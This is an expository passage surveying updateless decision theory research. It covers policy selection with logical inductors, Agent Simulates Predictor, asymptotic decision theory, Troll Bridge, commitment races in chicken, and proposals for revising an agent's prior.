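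The drawback is that the answer depends on which series the agent considers. If the series includes only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, and the agent learns to refuse in exactly the same situation. The choice of series therefore largely takes the place of the prior in UDT. The post's rule of thumb is to use the broader series when there is no reason to prefer another, but its author did not expect anyone to find a universal rule. The agent also ignores the lasting effects of any single decision, such as an early mistake that lowers its payoff forever. The trusted counterfactual is also an unsolved problem, so the proposal shows only that overcoming one obstacle might help overcome the other.

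In the comments, a reader suggested that averaging introduces artificial uncertainty about mathematics, and wondered whether it was a way to "un-update". The author thought the two were different. Un-updating would choose a specific fact and return the inductor to a state before it knew that fact. Averaging uses the inductor's latest stage, and is more like pretending not to know which problem in the series the agent is facing.

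### Putting new questions to an early stage

Returning to an early stage is difficult in practice because the later agent may ask about a sentence that the inductor had not yet considered. At stage n, an ordinary inductor has beliefs about only a limited list of sentences. It cannot price a new one in isolation, since a trader's bid for one sentence may depend on the price of any other. The inductor also has to keep traders from spending more than they have across all the questions that anyone might ask.

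*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, another post in Diffractor's series, proposes an inductor whose early stages can answer such questions. The post imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where sentences of length k live on floor k. A trader betting on floor k may look only at prices from floor k or below, on the same day or earlier. The trader carries its money up from floor to floor, and on each floor it can spend only what it brings or left there the day before. Pricing one sentence therefore requires solving only finitely many fixed-point problems, each of finite size, and no trader can overspend.

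When the later agent asks a question, the early stage can think about it for a time proportional to the question's length. "The trillionth digit of pi" is a short question that takes a very long calculation to answer, so the early stage doesn't learn the answer and the agent pays Omega. The agent refuses to pay if Omega's coin is the third digit of pi, because it already knows that digit is 4. It also refuses to bet on the parity of 206,892,346, because reading the number is enough to answer the question.

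This separates the facts the agent should ignore from the facts it should use, but the boundary depends on the wording. If Omega spent months describing the billionth digit as the "1 + 1 + 1 + …"-th, the agent would have time to calculate the digit and would keep its money. A commenter thought the amount of computation was irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega had worked out the digit before making the offer and would really have paid.

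Diffractor does not present the construction as finished. It ran into several technical obstacles and was not enough to let the series' decision procedure run on a logical inductor. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* also warns that an agent relying on early mathematical beliefs may never recover from a mistake in them. The essay says it would be good to have a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent has become smart, but it does not identify one.

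## Choosing a policy at an early stage and acting on later beliefs

An agent that returns to an early stage of its inductor gets the ignorance it wanted, but also poor beliefs. Policy selection limits this problem by using the early stage only to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor much further, and the policy acts on the later, better beliefs. The method came from an attempt to fix exploration.

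### From unexpected actions to foreseeable policies

Exploration misleads the agent in Newcomb's problem because it shows only the results of actions that others did not expect. *Predictable Exploration* makes two changes to the exploration rule to try to show the agent what happens when others expect its behavior.

One change is to explore over policies instead of actions. A policy can cooperate conditionally or choose at random, and trying out foreseeable actions would not teach the agent the value of doing either. In matching pennies, for example, other players may foresee that the agent will use the policy "pick a side at random" and still be unable to guess the side. For games in which both players move at once, the post suggests a small family of policies that turn the agent's estimate of the other player's move into a probability for its own. NicerBot, from the earlier prisoner's dilemma,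 is one of these policies.

The other change is that the agent chooses its policy at an early stage, using the inductor's prices at that stage to decide whether to explore and which policy to explore. The inductor cannot yet predict the exploration, so every policy keeps a reasonable probability and the agent can estimate each policy's value by conditioning on it. Anyone who runs the inductor for longer can work out whether the agent explored and which policy it picked, and can respond to that choice.

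Stopping the inductor early and acting on its prices would also make the agent predictable, but less intelligent. A policy that takes the later prices as input avoids most of this loss.

### The procedure

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post that Abram Demski wrote in December 2017, turns the idea into a definition. Let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm of n. At step n the agent does the following:

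1. It runs the inductor to the early stage m = f(n).
2. For each policy p in a finite set of candidates, it calculates E_m(U_x | f(x) = m and the agent uses p at step x).
3. It checks a self-referential exploration sentence that stage m cannot predict. If the sentence is true, the agent picks a candidate pseudorandomly. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the highest value.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n and takes the action that the policy gives for the prices P_n.

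The formula in step 2 uses an unknown step x because n may be too large for the early stage to have beliefs about. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, the agent consults stage 20 at every step from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. At stage 20, the market may not yet trade in sentences long enough to contain these numbers. The agent therefore values each policy by its expected result at an unspecified step that consults stage 20. It should lose little by this, since the policy can look at the real n when it acts. To make the early beliefs good enough, the post also assumes an inductor that resists traders with exponential computing time, not just polynomial time.

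A candidate policy can be any program that takes P_n and returns an action, but the interesting ones are mostly simple. The LIEDT rule, for example, only compares conditional expectations that P_n supplies. The agent chooses at the early stage how to use its later beliefs, and most of the computation goes into forming those later beliefs.

The set of candidate policies has to grow, or it might never include the best one. It also has to grow slowly, because the agent picks the policy with the highest estimated value, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose the agent has an accurate estimate for a policy worth 0.55, and 1,000 new candidates arrive, each really worth 0.5. If the new estimates are off by up to 0.1 in either direction, some of the new policies will probably look worth nearly 0.6, and the agent will pick one of them. The estimate for each candidate may improve with time, but if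 new candidates arrive too quickly, the agent can keep choosing overestimated ones.

Traders can correct this if they have time. A trader can sell conditional contracts on all the policies whose estimates are close to the highest. It can't sell only the contract on the highest one, because its trades must vary continuously with the prices. The contracts on policies the agent doesn't use are void, and the contract on the one it does use pays less than its price on average, so the trader profits and the inflated estimates fall. The set of policies must therefore grow slowly enough for a trader with limited time to go through the leading candidates. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth works but did not calculate it.

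Paul Christiano commented that the procedure seemed very close to UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent decides how long to think before choosing a program to run. Demski acknowledged that he knew of no problem that policy selection should get right and UDT2 should get wrong. He claimed that policy selection has the advantage of a precise definition. It is also only mostly updateless, and f determines how updateless it is.

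### What the agent compares at the early stage

In several of the earlier problems, comparing the average payoffs of whole policies before the crucial fact is known gives the right answer, and the agent's early estimates should approach those averages. The two bills are not a problem, because the agent sometimes explores the policy of taking $10 and learns its payoff.

In the logical mugging, the agent pays Omega if the digit's parity is too hard to compute by stage f(n). The two parities then have about equal probability when the agent chooses its policy, and what it learns by stage n cannot change that choice. If the parity can be settled by stage f(n), the agent refuses. With a slower-growing f, the agent would pay for more coins but have worse beliefs when it chooses. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier coins must take more absurd possibilities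 seriously.

The same reasoning should apply to Garrabrant's problem of the hidden bit. At stage f(n) the agent does not know the bit, so it can compare the average payoffs of all four policies and choose the best, whereas an LIDT agent learns to take $10 every time.

XOR blackmail takes more care to set up, because the predictor must know how the agent would respond to a letter before deciding whether to send one. The post supposes that the predictor watches a simulated copy of the agent, whose deductive process reports a letter whether or not the real agent ever gets one. At stage f(n) no letter has arrived, and the disaster is equally likely under either policy, so the agent chooses to refuse to pay.

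In a comment on the post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide then how to respond. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that all information divides neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use. A policy is more flexible, since it determines how the agent will respond to each fact.

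### Agent Simulates Predictor

Policy selection helps most clearly in Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem mentioned earlier in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that works out the prediction before choosing takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent does worse than it would have with less time to think.

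*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, credited to Slepnev, for agents that search for proofs. The predictor searches only short proofs, but it uses ZFC, which is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent uses Peano arithmetic and searches much longer proofs. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and acts on the first proof it finds.

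1. The agent's search is long enough to include a step-by-step record of the predictor's calculation, so Peano arithmetic proves what is in the box.
2. If the box is full, there is a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, there is a proof that taking both pays $1,000 and no proof of anything better, so the agent takes both again.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

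If the two swap axioms, the agent can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000. A commenter observed that in the original case, where the agent fails, its axioms do not prove that the predictor's are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried that the agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing, and finds no proof that it would pay $1,000,000.

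With logical inductors, the difference in axioms disappears, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. Only the difference in time remains, with the agent using P_n and the predictor using P_g(n) for some g(n) < n. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take only that box, up to $1,000,000. LIEDT fails here as it did with a shared inductor, because the predictor cannot predict the agent's exploration steps. If the agent explores on 1% of steps, it ends up taking one box about 0.5% of the time and earns about $6,000 per step.

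A policy-selecting agent does better if f(n) is much smaller than g(n), because the predictor can then run the whole calculation that selects the policy and respond to the result. When exploration selects "always take both boxes", the predictor leaves the box nearly empty. When it selects "always take one box", the predictor makes the box nearly full. The agent learns that the first policy is worth about $1,000 and the second about $1,000,000, so it chooses to take one box. At stage n it can calculate exactly what is in the box, but the policy it is following ignores this.

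Against some predictors, an agent can do slightly better than by always one-boxing. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box whenever it gives at least a 95% probability to one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is then to take one box on just over 95% of steps and both on the rest, choosing the steps with a self-referential sentence whose truth value the predictor can't foresee. The opaque box is always full, and the agent gets the extra $1,000 on almost 5% of steps, so it averages about $1,000,050.

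Doing the same thing with proofs is harder. An agent that searched only short proofs and then acted would do well, since it could prove that one-boxing leads the predictor to a proof of one-boxing. But a sensible agent should stop early in this problem and keep thinking in others. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, to reason its way to stopping here, the agent must be early enough that the predictor can still prove what it does, but late enough to verify that the predictor's short proofs never lead to false conclusions. Bounded versions of Löb's theorem make it very unlikely, according to the comment, that any length of search meets both requirements. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without such a proof, so it probably does have a suitable time to stop.

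Demski applies the same reasoning to an agent whose creator built it to plant flowers. The creator inspected the code and would have run it only if the agent would predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But if the deductive process supplies it with sense data or axioms about itself early on, it already knows that it exists and no longer has a reason to plant. So whether policy selection succeeds depends on f and on what the designer feeds into the inductor and when.

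### Cooperating slightly more than the other player

Demski's account of the prisoner's dilemma is plausible but unproven. He expects the agent to settle on something like NicerBot. Its merits are easy to see with the earlier payoffs, which are 0.75 each for mutual cooperation, 0.25 each for mutual defection, and 1 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. Suppose NicerBot accurately estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a probability one percentage point higher.

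| The other player cooperates | NicerBot cooperates | The other player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1% of the time | 0.2575 |
| half the time | 51% | 0.5075 |
| 99% of the time | 100% | 0.7525 |
| always | 100% | 0.75 |

The other player therefore does best by cooperating 99% of the time. Full cooperation between two NicerBots is not quite an equilibrium, because either could gain a little by cooperating slightly less. Demski thought the players might fluctuate near this point.

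A shrewder opponent could do better by training the agent. It could defect against NicerBot, accepting a poor payoff of about 0.26 for a while, and cooperate only when the agent tries a more generous policy while exploring. Suppose that this policy cooperates 30 percentage points more often than the opponent, and that the opponent then cooperates 70% of the time. The agent always cooperates, and earns 0.525 to the opponent's 0.825. This is still far more than the agent earns with any policy the opponent punishes, so it learns to be generous. The agent optimises each step separately, so it cannot resist an opponent that accepts lower payoffs at some steps to shape the agent's policy at later ones.

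A commenter replied that NicerBot is not exploitable in any strong sense, because a player that always defects gets almost nothing from it. That is true of NicerBot, but the trained agent has abandoned it for a policy the opponent prefers. *Predictable Exploration* suggested adding more stages, so that the agent would first decide how to choose a policy and might notice that someone is shaping its choices. The earliest stage would still have to be good enough to trust with that decision.

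Demski expected the outcome to change greatly if the two players use different functions f. The player that chooses at an earlier stage is easier to predict, and the other has to respond to a policy it can already see. He noted that little is known about games even between the simpler LIDT agents.

### Why Troll Bridge defeats every f

In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross once it finds a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The same Löbian argument applies with stage f(n) in place of stage n, so choosing a policy early only delays the refusal. A slower f helps with the mugging, where the coins can get harder as n grows, but a single proof about the bridge covers every sufficiently large n. With the base-2 logarithm, a proof that appeared at stage 1,000 would not affect the agent's choices until step 2^1000, which no agent will ever reach. But an agent that used such early stages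 would be choosing its policy based on beliefs that nobody has reason to trust.

Christiano did not believe the argument, and asked what would happen if a trader that started with 90% of the money wanted to cross. Demski answered that such a trader would lose its influence at once if prices jump to 1 when a proof appears, but accepted that the argument might fail if prices responded more slowly. The enforcer in the remedy described earlier is such a trader, but its designer had to replace the standard market to protect it.

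### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), proposed in late 2016, was an earlier response to Agent Simulates Predictor. It avoids exploration by giving the agent embedders, which are descriptions of the problem with an empty slot for a strategy. For Newcomb's problem, one embedder puts the same strategy in the agent's place and in the predictor's forecast. Given this embedder, the agent estimates the payoff of each strategy on a list and follows the one with the highest estimate. It estimates $1,000,000 for always taking one box and $1,000 for always taking both, so it takes one.

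*Where Does ADT Go Wrong* explains the harder part, learning the right embedder. The agent substitutes itself into each embedder and discards those whose predicted payoff differs from the payoff it actually expects. It then chooses the remaining embedder with the highest predicted payoff.

This optimism seems to cause a disaster in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Let swerving pay 0.8, going straight while the other swerves pay 1, and a crash pay 0. The post considers three embedders for two ADT agents:

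- **Copy** gives both drivers the strategy in the slot. Always going straight pays 0.
- **Delusion** gives that strategy to one driver, while the other believes it faces an ADT agent whatever it really faces.
- **Spoofer** gives that strategy to one driver, and the other knows what strategy it faces. If the first always goes straight, the second swerves, and the first gets 1.

All three pass the test because each describes reality correctly when the agent puts itself in the slot. The agent chooses the spoofer because it promises the best outcome, and so goes straight. The other driver reasons the same way, and they crash.

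The post first suggests that one assumption explains both ADT's success against a predictor and its failure against its twin. The agent assumes it can get any other agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. The post then puts more of the blame on the test, which should check the payoff of the strategy the agent finally chooses. The spoofer would fail that check, since two agents that go straight never get 1. But the author suspected that this change would turn ADT into something like LIDT, which takes both boxes.

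A later write-up disputed that ADT crashes. If the agent kept going straight, it would keep getting 0 while the spoofer predicted 1, so the spoofer would fail the test and the agent would return to swerving. One of ADT's inventors objected that this write-up uses actions where the original theory uses whole agents. If the spoofer is given the ADT agent itself, it correctly predicts a crash and passes the test. The original theory also required similar strategies to get similar payoffs, which would rule out the spoofer. Whether ADT crashes therefore depends on the version of the theory and on which embedders it may consider.

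The write-up also found an error in the original optimality proof, which the inventor acknowledged. Suppose an agent earns 1 for making the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always choosing left or always choosing right earns 1, but the original rule mixes equally good strategies evenly, which earns only 0.5. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* recovers a performance guarantee under extra conditions. It adds a test that compares the payoff from putting an action in the slot with the agent's own expected payoff conditional on that action. The guarantee therefore covers only cases where the embedder's counterfactual roughly agrees with the ordinary conditional estimate, which is much less than was originally claimed for ADT.

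ADT also needs a finite list of embedders, because an optimistic agent with an infinite list may never learn. For example, if a button gives an electric shock at every press, there is always another embedder in which the shocks stop after the next press and rewards follow forever, so the agent may keep pressing. An ADT agent also doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. ADT's inventor suggested using a little computing power to choose which agent to imitate and a lot to run it, but found this unsatisfying because nothing determines how much computing power the choice should get. This is policy selection with the same free choice of f.

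### Borrowing estimates from an early stage

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* stays closer to LIEDT. Its agent explores at an early stage k, so that a predictor can foresee the exploration. The agent values its likely actions by its latest beliefs, P_n, but for an action with a very small probability under P_n, it uses the early estimate, E_k(U | A = a and the agent explored). In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early estimate for taking both boxes is about $1,000, so the agent takes one.

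But the borrowed estimate ignores everything the agent has learned since stage k. Suppose taking both boxes pays an extra $1,000,000 when a sentence X is true, where X is a pseudorandom coin whose value the agent knows at stage n. The agent should take both boxes exactly when X is true. If it does, the predictor, which can't foresee X, puts $500,000 in the opaque box. When X is false, taking one box is therefore worth $500,000. But the early estimate for taking both includes half of the bonus plus the $1,000, a total of $501,000, so the agent would take both boxes when it should take one.

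The remedy is to get the payoffs from the early stage and the probability of X from the late one:

E_n(U | A = a) = the sum over x of E_k(U | A = a, the agent explored, X = x) × P_n(X = x | the agent explored).

With X false, taking both boxes is now worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box. With X true, it values taking both at $1,501,000 and taking one at $1,000,000, so it takes both.

This works only if X is independent of the agent's exploratory action at stage k. Otherwise the late beliefs about X reveal the action, and the agent is again supposing something it knows to be false. The post therefore replaces X with a variable Y that is independent of the action but preserves as much information about X as possible. The name comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for releasing statistics without revealing much about any one person, because Y must not reveal the agent's action.

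The author later added a notice that the article has major flaws. Its theorem and examples need a different measure of how much information Y should preserve. More seriously, X must be chosen well, and making it rich in information is not enough. The construction doesn't specify which facts to include or which stage k to use. Even if the theorem held, it would establish only that some suitable logical inductor exists, one in which a wealthy trader keeps the agent confident that it will take the best constant action.

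The same author then designed a simpler setting, without logical inductors, for testing such ideas. An agent receives an accurate prior about its own behavior and an observation from which it can infer whether it is about to explore. It must estimate the payoff of every action, and the test measures how much it earns and whether its estimate for the action it takes is accurate. If the agent ignores the observation, its estimates are well defined but waste information. If it conditions on the observation, it learns what it will do, so the other actions have probability zero and their estimates are undefined.

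A follow-up describes an agent that earns as much as possible in this setting, except for what it loses by exploring. The agent considers different ways to split its observation into information about its exploration and information about the world. It picks the split with the highest expected utility under its prior, then forgets the information about its exploration. The solution relies on reflective oracles. The author acknowledged that the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and would be afraid to cross the troll's bridge.

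### A hack without a principle

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty hack", though one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of. Its results are asymptotic, and it offers no principle for choosing f, which sets the early stage. That stage must be late enough for the inductor's beliefs to settle down, but early enough that the inductor has not yet learned the fact the agent should not act on.

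Choosing a policy at an early stage also leaves reflective stability unsettled. If the agent chooses one policy for a whole series of decisions, that policy would probably gain little by replacing itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could check the inductor's beliefs about what the other policy would do and do the same. But the policy is then fixed. Ideally, an agent that keeps learning could think longer about which policy to have, and Demski doubted that the approach would allow this.

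Demski nevertheless concludes from it that ordinary conditioning is all an agent will ever have for evaluating counterfactuals. People judge decision problems from the outside, where they can easily substitute one agent for another and compare the results. An agent inside the problem is one particular agent, and has no function that gives the result for each possible agent. Demski argues that theories that promise to supply the missing counterfactuals have so much freedom that anyone proposing one can build in whatever answer they want. He thinks an agent can still recover most of the outside view by conditioning from an early stage, when it has not yet settled what it will do. Different stages give different versions of the problem, and none of them is the correct one.

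This fits the cases in which policy selection succeeds. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the agent's policy still counts as evidence about the prediction at the early stage, but not at the late stage. Troll Bridge is harder to reconcile with it, because conditioning with the beliefs at any sufficiently late f(n) gives crossing a terrible value, although an agent that crossed by choice would be safe. The later proposal lets counterfactual and conditional estimates differ in situations the agent merely supposes, in an attempt to add what conditioning leaves out.

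## How long to think before committing to a policy

Policy selection leaves one choice to the designer, the function f. It must give the agent enough time to avoid acting on poor beliefs, but not so much that the agent learns things it would be better off not knowing before it commits. *Predictable Exploration* recommends deciding at the earliest stage where the agent can decide sensibly, but does not define "sensibly".

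Sometimes no choice of f satisfies both requirements. Suppose the inductor has reasonable beliefs about Omega from stage 30 onwards and can compute the parity of Omega's digit by stage 40. The agent pays for the right reason only if it picks its policy between stages 30 and 39. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it does so on every step from about one billion to about one trillion. If f(n) is half of n, it does so only on steps 60 to 79. If the inductor could compute the parity by stage 20, no f would work, because the agent would know the parity before it understood the offer.

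### Facts the agent can safely learn first

The agent can learn something before choosing its policy, and the 2018 post arguing that Omega tampered with the agent's prior describes a case where doing so increases the payoff. The stakes are the same as with the digits of pi, $1 to pay on a 0 and $2 to gain on a 1, but Omega now uses a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can first look at a hint, another bit that matches Omega's bit 75% of the time.

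An agent that ignores the hint and always pays earns $0.50 on average, as before. The hint shows when the deal is good:

- After a hint of 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25.
- After a hint of 0, it is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

The agent should therefore pay only after a hint of 1, which earns $0.625 on average.

This calculation assumes that Omega keeps the hint fixed. When Omega's bit is 1, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on a 0, and the imagined agent must see some hint too. Omega might give it the hint that the real agent saw. Or it might always give it a hint of 0, since that is the likelier hint when the bit is 0. The best policy is different in each case:

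| Policy | Omega keeps the real hint | Omega always imagines a hint of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only after a hint of 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only after a hint of 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the right-hand column, an agent that looks at the hint and then does what seems best never pays. After a hint of 1, its response has no effect on what Omega imagines, so paying only loses money. After a hint of 0, paying is worth −$0.25. The agent therefore earns nothing. It could have earned $0.625 by choosing its policy before looking, because it could then commit to paying after a 0, which it must do to collect after a 1.

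The post generalises the left-hand column. If the payoff never depends on what the agent would have done had some fact X been different, then learning X before choosing a policy for everything else cannot lower the agent's expected payoff. For each value of X, the best policy is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without knowing X, so choosing after learning X is at least as good on average. This is the standard proof that free information cannot lower expected payoff, applied to policies instead of actions.

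This supports the post's advice that, before committing, the agent should learn whatever Omega will leave unchanged. The advice is a better guide than a fixed amount of thinking time, but to follow it the agent has to know how Omega imagines the alternative. The proof also uses ordinary probabilities and, according to the post, doesn't quite cover logical inductors.

Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a coin of unknown bias. Omega picks the bias uniformly at random and lets the agent watch some practice flips. If the real flip lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same practice flips. The agent should then refuse if it thinks the probability of heads is above 10/11. Nine heads in nine practice flips would leave it indifferent, and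 ten in ten would make it refuse.

Omega might instead pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the sequences of practice flips the agent might have seen. The agent should then always pay, even after a long run of heads.

The authors would like an agent that is uncertain about mathematics to behave in the same way, using what it learns unless it has a reason not to, but they don't yet know how to build one. For a coin, it is clear what counts as an observation, but thinking for longer changes an agent's beliefs in many ways that no list of observed facts captures.

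### Letting an even earlier stage decide

The agent could also choose how to use its early stage. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo proposed running the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and using those beliefs to decide how to use stage f(n), which the agent would then use to decide how to act on stage n.

With the base-2 logarithm, the first decision comes very early. At step 1,048,576, f(n) is 20 and f(f(n)) is 4, so everything the agent does depends on an inductor that has run for four steps. Even at step 2^1000, f(f(n)) is only 9.

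Drawing on joint work with Demski, Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no fully satisfactory version of updatelessness is likely to exist. In a comment on Ngo's proposal, he wrote that he and Demski had tried adding levels. Each new level gives the agent another chance to avoid learning something too soon, but it also means the agent makes its first decision when its beliefs are sillier. The designer still has to choose how fast f should grow.

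Soto also thinks that the two goals contradict each other. Early on, the agent has not learned enough to have good beliefs, but later it has learned so much that its beliefs cause trouble. To stop at the right point, it must already know which facts it should learn, so it must have thought about them or been lucky with its starting beliefs. Demski, answering Ngo, had preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore. Soto agreed that an answer would have to depend on the human prior and what our world is like, so he does not expect one from a general theorem.

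### Learning everything and then ignoring some of it

Soto argues that letting an agent learn every fact and then decide which ones to use only moves the problem, because that decision either depends on the facts or it doesn't. Suppose an agent knows that Omega's digit is even and considers ignoring this. Ignoring it would cost $100 and gain nothing, so if the decision depends on the digit, the agent will use the fact and refuse to pay. If the agent decides without consulting the digit, it is being updateless in the usual way, and the quality of the decision depends on its earlier beliefs.

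There is an exception when the agent knows exactly where a fact will matter. If it will need a digit of pi only to answer a question on a quiz show, it can plan to compute the digit there, answer, and forget it. If it will need its ignorance only for one particular offer from Omega, it can commit to accepting that offer, then learn the digit and use it for everything else. In general, though, an agent doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts it will need.

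An agent that never revises its prior also takes a large risk. Soto compares it to a gambler who maximises expected wealth by staking everything on each favourable bet, and so eventually loses it all. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule stakes only a fraction each time and lasts longer. Agents that keep learning might similarly outlast agents that bet everything on their prior, but might also lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

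He thinks policy selection with a slowly learning early stage is the best available compromise. The early stage might recommend paying Omega, and the agent would then pay for a very long time. Eventually the early stage would learn the digit and recommend refusing. He also thinks any problem this method can't solve has no solution.

### Commitment races

Early commitment becomes more dangerous when several agents attempt it at once. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) explains this with the game of chicken. An updateless driver can commit to going straight. The other driver will swerve if it learns of this and then does what is best for itself. The updateless driver therefore always wants the option of moving first, and it loses nothing by having that option, because it can adopt the policy of deciding later.

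If both drivers are updateless, each tries to commit before the other does, which means deciding with less information and less time to think. Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing a single action.

In the earlier game of chicken, swerving is worth 0.8, going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 1, and crashing is worth 0. Suppose each driver initially thinks the other will swerve with 90% probability. Each then expects 0.9 from committing to go straight, which is more than 0.8, so both commit and crash. Their guesses were wrong, but each committed early to avoid waiting for better information.

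An agent can lose its advantage without observing the other driver. Soto points out that thinking about what an opponent will probably do is a rough simulation of that opponent. Once the agent concludes that the other driver will go straight, it wants to swerve, and an opponent who can predict this will go straight. The agent may therefore decide to commit before thinking further. Soto is unsure how many agents would start with beliefs that lead to this, and expects most strategic thinking to be safe. He worries that an agent might commit while it still has wild opinions about the other players.

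Demski connects the problem to whether the players share a prior. UDT works for a single agent because its possible selves share one, but different agents have no reason to. If each agent sets aside what it has learned, it also sets aside the experience of a common world that made their beliefs similar.

Game theorists also usually explain how players settle on an equilibrium by supposing that they learn from repeated play, real or imagined. An agent that refuses to learn cannot find out which equilibrium it is in. Demski therefore suggested an agent that learns to be updateless. It would aim for guarantees about learning that let it handle the problems UDT gets right, instead of starting from a fixed prior. He did not know whether this would help agents coordinate.

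### Whether thinking longer can be exploited

A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argued that nobody can exploit an agent merely because it thinks for longer. Suppose an opponent turns itself into a reckless driver because it expects the agent to swerve. The agent can refuse to swerve for such opponents, which removes the opponent's reason for becoming reckless.

To make this precise, the commenter defined an agent that searches for proofs about its payoffs and swerves unless it can prove that the opponent will swerve. Another participant asked how a human with far less computing power should play against it. The human can go straight, reasoning that the agent will prove this and find that swerving has the higher payoff. The commenter accepted that the human wins despite the agent's extra computing power, and explained that a human who assumes that the agent's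 axioms are consistent can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself.

In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky disputed that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an agent never has to remain ignorant unless an opponent specifically punishes knowledge and loses something by doing so. Soto agreed that the agent can learn everything, but it has to decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which facts, and this decision rests on its prior.

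Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Soto replied that greater intelligence does not make every task easier. For example, a Go player who improves can beat a fixed opponent more easily, but not a copy of themselves. Smarter agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

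Another commenter would settle the choice by having the agent use the results of all its calculations and be updateless only about observations. This agent has no reason to avoid thinking, so a commitment race among such agents would stop. It would still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but it would refuse Omega's offer when a digit of pi replaces the coin flip. The commenter accepted this loss because such offers seem rare, and thought the agent could make a binding commitment if one came up.

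Soto answered that the division between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents may still gain by committing before they calculate. He also thought that bargaining between agents often has the same structure as a logical mugging, so the loss might not be rare. The agent could still make a binding commitment, but only before it had thought much, which brings back the original problem. The commenter was willing to accept that the theory doesn't do everything one might want.

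Someone else proposed punishing bullies. The agent first offers to take turns, so that each driver swerves half the time and gets (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 on average. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the agent also goes straight with some probability s. The bully then gets 1 − s on average, so if s is above 10%, an opponent that foresees this response does better by taking turns. Against a bully, s = 10% lowers the agent's average payoff from 0.8 to 0.72. Soto objected that opponents may have a different idea of a fair split and may punish the agent for insisting on its own. Whether the agent should adopt this policy depends on its beliefs about its opponents, and it has to form those beliefs at some stage.

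### Revising the prior

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to correct a bad prior while keeping most of the benefits of commitment. When an agent discovers a possibility it had never considered, it adds that possibility to its prior and follows the policy that would have been best under the revised prior. It still does not update on its ordinary observations. For example, suppose an agent has committed to paying Omega and then realises that there might also be a predictor who rewards people for refusing. It would give this predictor some prior probability and recalculate whether a policy of paying is worthwhile. It would not refuse merely because it had seen the coin land tails.

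This helps with hypotheses that the agent overlooked. It doesn't remove the trade-off, because the agent still has to choose which revisions to allow, and another player could benefit from knowing that it will revise. Soto sees the proposal as a way to find partial commitments that look good given our current understanding of game theory.

One commenter argued that the agent should always follow the revised policy. If the agent knows a specific reason why this could be harmful, such as an opponent who would punish it, the revised prior will include that reason and can lead the agent to stop. If it knows of no such reason, assuming that continuing is harmful would be arbitrary.

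All these versions of UDT need a prior, which describes what the agent believed beforehand, including which mathematical truths it knew. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, plus causal information for CDT. A problem such as counterfactual mugging doesn't specify the prior, so two UDT agents in the same situation can act differently.

Another proposal is that an agent's possible selves should not work against each other, so a policy is bad if another one would serve all their purposes better. But if an agent cares only about money in the world that turns out to be real, its goals depend on how the coin landed, and it may refuse to pay Omega. An agent that treats the coin as an ordinary fact should pay. The proposal allows for many degrees of updatelessness, but nobody has worked out the details.

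### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

The argument for commitment relies on UDT agents being reflectively stable. Demski and colleagues prove some results about this for agents without computational limits. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give a particular response to one or more other observations. If we remove the modification and write the forced responses directly into the policy, we get an effective policy with the same outward behaviour.

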